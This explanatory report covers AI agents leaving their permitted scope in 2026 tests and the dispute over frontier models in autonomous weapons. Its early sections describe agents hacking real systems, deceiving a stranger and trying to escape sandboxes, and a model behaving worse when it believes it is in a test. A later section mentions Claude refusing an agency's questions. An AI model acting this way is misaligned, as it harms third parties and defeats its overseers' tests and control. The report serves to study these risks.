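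The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. A repeat of the exercise could easily produce a rate much higher or lower than 8%.

The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. That omission may account for some of the 19 actions, but permission to attack a simulated network doesn't seem to cover deceiving a stranger.

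AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review (one in 23,500), even though Mythos 5 was involved in both. The gap is mostly due to how each organisation selected its runs and how much opportunity the agents had to go out of scope. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do so.

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's runs doesn't by itself show that Mythos 5 is more willing to break rules. An agent can leave its scope only if it finds a way to, so a more capable model can score worse without being more willing. The risk to a potential victim is much the same either way.

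AISI can't yet be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Its analysis so far has found mixed evidence.

### Are newer models better behaved?

There is some good evidence that AI agents stay within their instructions. In the Princeton customer-service tests, recent models broke far fewer rules than a 2024 model. Anthropic also tested eight of its models on two kinds of simulated task that they could not complete without crossing a boundary: a hacking exercise and ordinary software work inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

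| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In software work, the newer models other than Mythos 5 did much better than the older ones. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic stresses, but worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is clearer evidence of recovery from one unusually bad model than of steady progress. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the exact order of the models. Its testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all the rates.

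None of the eight models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified re-creation of OpenAI's incident. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat at attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs. This suggests developers can reduce the problem by removing such tasks from training.

The Princeton results and the 2026 incidents are compatible because an airline's agent can nearly always finish its work within the rules, while many of the agents in the incidents had tasks that were impossible or that they judged to be impossible. A low violation rate on solvable tasks doesn't show what an agent will do when it can't complete a task within its instructions. Agents in military work would often face that situation. For example, the launcher an agent is looking for may have left, or the only route to the objective may cross an area its orders exclude.

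### When the model thinks it is in a test

In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they said, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This makes the result hard to interpret. The models might behave well whenever the stakes are real, but they might also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Mythos 5 did its damage on the real internet while insisting that it was in a simulation.

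For a model that does harm only when it takes its surroundings for a simulation,

rate of harm = chance that it thinks it is in a simulation × chance that it then does harm

Suppose a model does harm in 40% of the cases where it believes it is in a simulation, and never otherwise. If it believes this in 80% of tests, it will do harm in 32% of them. With that same test result, its rate of harm in real use could be 0.4% if it mistakes 1% of real tasks for simulations, or 8% if it mistakes 20% of them. Anthropic suspects that its models, when unsure, lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

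A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials without a violation. By the rule of three, its violation rate should be below 1 in 1,000. But if it recognised 95% of the trials as tests, only 150 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper limit rises to 2%. More trials of the same kind would help very little, so testers would need trials that the model can't tell from real work.

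Testers can't settle the matter by asking the model either, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Replaying a situation with different evidence is a better test because it shows whether the model's actions change, but testers can only replay situations they already know about. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

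This problem would be acute for armed forces, because they make their exercises as realistic as they can and run them on the same screens and networks that they use in operations. An agent that had spent months in such exercises would have some reason to think a real operation was another exercise.

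## Why do some developers say frontier AI is not fit for autonomous weapons, and who disagrees?

Months before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, it refused to let them run weapons by themselves. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It objects to the weapons because it thinks the software doesn't work well enough, while its objection to the surveillance is about rights and doesn't depend on how well the software works.

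### Anthropic's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case on 26 February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he describes fully autonomous weapons as those that remove people from the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. His argument has three premises, of which he leaves the first unstated:

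1. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself must be highly reliable, because its mistakes can kill soldiers and civilians.
2. Today's frontier AI systems are not that reliable.
3. Such weapons need guardrails and oversight to make up for the judgement that trained troops exercise, and the guardrails don't exist yet.

He concludes that Anthropic would knowingly be supplying a dangerous product. Anthropic repeated the second premise the next day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. The third premise matters because a good enough safeguard can make an unreliable component acceptable, as when a simple shutdown program backs up a complex controller.

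This claim is about present technology. Amodei calls partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and says fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but says it did not accept. According to Transformer, Anthropic also pitched for a $100 million Pentagon prize for voice-controlled drone swarms, which would fit its position if people still chose the targets. Anthropic's argument does not support the view that no machine should ever decide to kill, since it implies that a reliable enough weapon with the right safeguards would be acceptable.

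Anthropic's stand put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). But a reputation for caution helps it win other customers, and the contract was tiny for a company that went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In *Anthropic’s prospectus*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that the document Anthropic issued to investors for the share sale reveals the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so an admission there is weaker evidence than a test result. Anthropic had mixed motives, as any company would, and they don't settle whether its claim is true.

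### How reliable would be reliable enough?

Amodei gives no figure for how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. If the first premise required perfection, it would rule out every weapon in service and every soldier. His reference to the judgement of "highly trained, professional troops" suggests that he is comparing the machine with people.

People make terrible mistakes as well. The American strike on the school at Minab in February killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg reported that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI played a role, and that some staff had depended too heavily on the Maven Smart System to select targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The strike is a poor measure of either human or AI reliability, because people and software both contributed to the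 choice of target.

Even an accurate comparison of error rates per strike could mislead, because a machine can strike much more often. Suppose human crews attack 1,000 targets a month and one in 200 is wrong, for a total of five wrongful attacks. An autonomous system that is twice as accurate but attacks 10,000 targets a month would make 25 wrongful attacks. A commander might reply that the extra attacks shorten the war or replace artillery barrages that would have killed more civilians. That could be right in a particular campaign, but it would need separate evidence about that campaign.

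Armies already use drones that complete an attack by themselves, even though these are still less accurate than skilled humans, according to Transformer. But a person chooses the target of a drone like the Bumblebee, which limits what it can hit by mistake. A weapon that picks its own targets can misidentify anything within its range, so the standard of reliability ought to be stricter for choosing a target than for homing in on one.

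The best objection to a very high standard is that soldiers may die while a useful weapon is delayed. If a weapon would save ten soldiers a month, holding it back for six months of testing would mean 60 more deaths. An enemy may also go ahead with its own weapons in the meantime. Transformer describes a race in which each country keeps building because none trusts the others to stop, and cites an estimate of almost $18 billion for a year's spending on autonomous weapons.

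Urgency is a good argument for testing quickly and accepting some risk, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests, because the most frequent failures take the fewest trials to find. By the rule of three, about 300 realistic trials without a failure show a failure rate below 1%, which would take a month at ten trials a day. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take most of a year at that pace, and a commander under attack might reasonably refuse to wait that long. The urgency also applies much less to frontier models than to autonomous weapons in general, because frontier models are too slow to steer a drone in its last seconds of flight.

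### Does the evidence show that today's models fall short?

No public test has put a frontier model in charge of a weapon, so all the evidence for the second premise is indirect. In the tests described earlier, drone-steering programs written by models nearly always missed camouflaged vehicles, models gave contradictory answers about nuclear crises, and Vals AI found that Opus 5.5 often marked the Minab school as a military target. The break-ins of 2026 may be the closest comparison to a model with authority to fire, because the models acted on the real world and carried on where a careful person would have stopped.

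The results are consistent with Amodei's premise that frontier AI is "not reliable enough" for autonomous weapons, but they don't establish it as he stated it. "Not reliable enough" is a claim about a failure rate, and neither February statement gives a rate, a threshold or a test result that would lead the company to change its position.

It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that nobody has publicly shown frontier models to be reliable enough, and that claim is sufficient for Anthropic's position. In aviation and under the Pentagon's own weapons policy, whoever wants to field a system has to produce evidence that it is reliable, and a missing test counts against deployment. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to prove that the models would fail.

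One reply is that the relevant evidence may be secret. Anthropic has supplied custom models to national security customers, but the public tests cover only commercial models. The company presumably knows more about its custom models than outsiders, and it was arguing against a use of its own product. Its claim therefore deserves some weight, though less than a published result would.

Another reply is that models improve too fast for the claim to stay true. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task models complete at 80% success was doubling about every four months. If that pace held, the length more than quadrupled between February and mid-November. Yet after the Vals test, Anthropic's spokesperson, Eduardo Maia Silva, said frontier models were still too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, even for authorised users, according to IBTimes UK. His wording was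 almost identical to Amodei's in February, although Anthropic had replaced its leading models in between.

Anthropic could be right both times, because doing longer software tasks doesn't make a model better at telling combatants from civilians. But a claim about present technology needs checking against each new generation of models. Until Anthropic says what result would satisfy it, outsiders can't tell whether it made a fresh judgement in November or repeated a fixed policy.

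The premise is also limited to frontier systems. An armed force could build an autonomous weapon around a small vision model, and only Anthropic's point about missing guardrails would apply to it.

### Do the guardrails exist?

Amodei doesn't list the guardrails he has in mind. If he means procedures, the Pentagon can fairly answer that it has them. Its Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and senior review of many of them, and the laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions in an attack.

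But those procedures were written for weapons that do one job, and nobody has publicly shown that they work for a general-purpose model. The directive may not cover a model that ranks targets at headquarters. The office that oversees realistic testing has also lost about half its staff. The third premise is plausible if it means that nobody has adapted the military's safeguards to this technology, but too strong if it means that the military has none.

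If he means technical safeguards, evidence from Anthropic's own products supports him. According to NDTV, rules the company announced on 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement. When Vals asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to mark military targets, the model did so in 36% of responses, and in 82% when the researchers said the exercise was a video game. No automatic filter intervened. Such rules and filters are safeguards against misuse, whereas an authorised weapon would need safeguards against error, such as a separate program that blocks fire near a hospital. Still, Anthropic can't yet make its model follow the rules against misuse, which gives it reason to doubt safeguards against error too.

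Amodei writes that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on for critical judgement "without proper oversight", but he defines them as having nobody in the loop. The oversight would have to come from somewhere else, for instance from a commander who limits where and when the weapon operates, or an operator who can call it off.

A weapon needs less judgement when its use is tightly limited. One that may attack only warships, for one hour, in a stretch of sea without civilian traffic, doesn't need most of the knowledge a soldier needs in a city. So Anthropic's refusal looks too broad as a rule for every fully autonomous weapon. The exception may not matter much to Anthropic, because small specialised software suits such a narrow task and a navy would have little reason to want Claude.

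### Should the supplier or the state decide?

The Pentagon mostly argued that the decision was not Anthropic's to make, rather than that frontier models were reliable enough. In a memo on AI strategy of 9 January 2026, it insisted on using commercial AI regardless of the maker's usage policies, as long as the use complied with American law, according to The Decoder. A senior official told Axios that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic wasn't practical. By Amodei's account, the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". It also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to force the removal of its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs.

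Amodei calls these two threats contradictory, since one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is essential. But they are compatible, because an army that depends on a product has more reason to fear the conditions its supplier sets.

The argument for letting the state decide is strong on legitimacy, because voters can remove a government and Congress can question its officials, while nobody elected Anthropic. Officers also know things about an operation that a software company doesn't. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions, and says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. If several suppliers each attached their own conditions, a commander in the middle of a battle would have to remember what each model was allowed to do.

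The supplier's case is that it knows the model better than the buyer does. Its staff have seen the model fail in ways that a buyer may not discover for months, and they decide how to train it. According to The Decoder, Reuters found that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's engineers to adapt models trained to avoid harmful actions. A company that does this work is helping to develop the weapon, so it can reasonably ask what the weapon will do.

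Much of the disagreement comes from treating lawfulness and reliability as one question. American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so allowing "any lawful use" leaves the department's testers to decide whether a model is good enough. A supplier's veto adds little unless their tests are weak. It is worth having in that case, but a veto by one company just leads the department to buy from another.

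Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September that the department needs software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Markets correct bad products when buyers can see the faults and suffer from them, but many victims of a faulty targeting system would be foreign civilians rather than its buyers, and the error records would be secret.

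Michael also disputes how narrow Anthropic's conditions were. According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC in November that they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic had said in February that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from the two exceptions. The October rules on targeting software seem closer to Michael's description, but they came after the talks had failed, and a company's public rules need not match the terms of a government contract. If Michael is right, the dispute was about far more than fully autonomous weapons.

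### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Hours after Defense Secretary Hegseth took action against Anthropic on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. One of its published red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". This sounds stricter than Anthropic's red line, but Transformer finds the details much weaker.

OpenAI says weapons that its models assist will keep a human in the loop "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Its ban on high-stakes decisions is similarly limited to those that already require a person's approval. But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target. If the published wording reflects the contract, the limit on weapons may therefore exclude very little, and the Pentagon can change it by changing its own policy. Confirming this would require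 seeing the full contract.

OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud. It reasons that a weapon making split-second decisions must carry its model on board, since an enemy can cut the connection. Ross Andersen objected in *The Atlantic* that the boundary is "less a wall and more of a gradient", because mesh networks can link drones on the battlefield to distant data centres. He expects armed forces to keep as much of that connection as they can, since a better link makes the machine more intelligent. OpenAI's limit would still have some effect where jamming is heavy, but it would do little to keep a frontier model out of the decisions that lead up to a strike where the link holds.

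OpenAI's third safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that check how customers use its models. A source who knew about the negotiations told *The Verge* that a classifier couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack. That objection is hard to answer, because the review would happen outside the model. The source also said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block a use that the government considered legal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told his staff that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions.

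OpenAI and Anthropic may agree more about whether AI is ready for autonomous weapons than their contracts suggest. In Transformer's reading, both companies and the US military regard fully autonomous weapons as an inevitable part of future warfare. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in an agreement, since it stood to take over classified work that Anthropic was losing.

Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were more accommodating. An official told Axios that by mid-February they and OpenAI had all agreed to drop, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. The official said that one of the three, without naming it, had accepted "all lawful purposes" and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. All three were negotiating to expand into classified systems, where Anthropic had been first, so each could gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Musk had signed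 an open letter in 2015 urging the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, but in 2026 his rocket company SpaceX reportedly pitched for the same drone-swarm prize as Anthropic.

None of this shows that OpenAI, Google or xAI think their models are reliable enough to choose targets alone. A supplier that accepts any lawful use leaves that judgement to the buyer, who should not treat the signed contract as a technical assurance.

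### Is the line in the right place?

Heidy Khlaaf thinks Anthropic's position is too permissive, because such models may be too flawed for any military setting. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and has worked on the safety of critical software. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that commercial models were already entering intelligence, surveillance and targeting while public debate focused on hypothetical future weapons. They warned that these models contain personal data and exploitable weaknesses, and wanted military systems kept separate from commercial ones.

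The reliability argument is awkward for Anthropic because, according to Amodei, the government was using Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. If a model is too unreliable to choose a target alone, it may also be too unreliable to write the report an officer uses to choose one.

Anthropic could reply that the officer will catch the mistakes, but that requires time and independent information. If officers approve nearly every proposal, the machine is in effect choosing the targets, even though the directive would class the weapon as semi-autonomous. The reported overreliance on Maven before the Minab strike is the kind of failure one would expect from Khlaaf's argument, and it happened with people in the loop.

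The objection to using frontier AI in "any military setting" is too broad if taken literally. Armies translate manuals, write code and schedule repairs, and a mistake in a parts list usually does no more harm in an army than in a civilian organisation. The objection is much stronger for work that feeds into the use of force. Anthropic draws its line at taking humans out of the process entirely. A line based on how much harm an error does and how easily somebody can catch it would rule out some intelligence work, and might allow an autonomous weapon with very tight limits.

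### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on 27 February and issued the formal determination on 3 March. The determination bars Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, including the work of contractors and subcontractors. Hegseth issued it under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court.

| | First law | Second law |
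|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 2026, designation unlawful | 25 September 2026, designation upheld by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
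| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out | The court rejected Anthropic's claim |

The government needed to win only once, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), so contractors that rely on Claude remain exposed. The Washington case also depended on a kind of reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The latter is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular operation. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

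Anthropic warned that Claude might attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon's concern was that it might not act. For a commander in battle, a refusal can be as dangerous as an error, but the two need different remedies. Officers can look for refusals in an exercise, and a contract can settle many of them beforehand. Anthropic resolved the refusals in the court's record. Errors are harder to detect, because a model that confidently mistakes a school for a barracks gives no sign that anything is wrong.

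The judges also relied on Anthropic's influence over the model. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, its government version, once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, nearly any AI developer could pose a risk, since all of them train their models and most update them. The June presidential memorandum addresses the same concern less drastically by requiring government approval before a supplier materially changes a model.

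The appeals court considered only whether the defence secretary's judgement about the supplier was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. It didn't decide whether frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the ruling isn't evidence against Anthropic's technical claim.

In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards, and that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The second point matters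 for reliability because a supplier that expects punishment for saying its product isn't ready has a reason to keep quiet about faults.

Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case, saying it raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

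The Pentagon moved work away from Anthropic without waiting for the judges to rule. It still used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. By 10 September it had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish that month, Constantin reports. It had moved its work on Maven months earlier. In November Michael said the department no longer used Claude for war activities. Anthropic's refusal changed which models the Pentagon uses, but nobody has published a comparison of whether the replacements make fewer mistakes in that work.

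### A new command and the talks in Geneva

Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a function such as cyber operations. The command could collect failure data that single units would miss. But it would also have an interest in fielding more autonomous weapons, so somebody outside it should judge the tests.

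International law is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November by agreeing to spend two more years on possible rules. They plan to "elaborate" an accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

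Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so any one can block a text. Some observers and former military officials suggest negotiating outside it, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. That would be quicker, but the main producers of autonomous weapons could stay out.

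How urgent this is depends partly on whether armies already use such weapons, and accounts differ. Activists say drones that can strike independently have already been used in some conflicts. Experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) in August knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Both may be right, because a drone can choose a vehicle without being set to target people, and autonomous attacks are hard to confirm.

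The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), with the UN secretary-general, seeks to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon rather than all of them. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), these are weapons whose operators can't predict the outcome of using force and weapons designed to target people.

The first prohibition is close to Anthropic's argument. A model that recommends a nuclear option on one run and a conventional one on the next would probably be barred, while a more predictable successor might be allowed. The second prohibition would still apply as models improve, because it rests on an objection to reducing a human life to sensor data, however accurate the sensor. Anthropic did not raise this objection in its February statements.

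Until states reach an agreement, national policy and the terms suppliers can negotiate into their contracts set the limits on frontier models in weapons. European developers are in the same position, as Constantin notes, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a European company that thought its model unfit for a weapon would have no regulator to appeal to.
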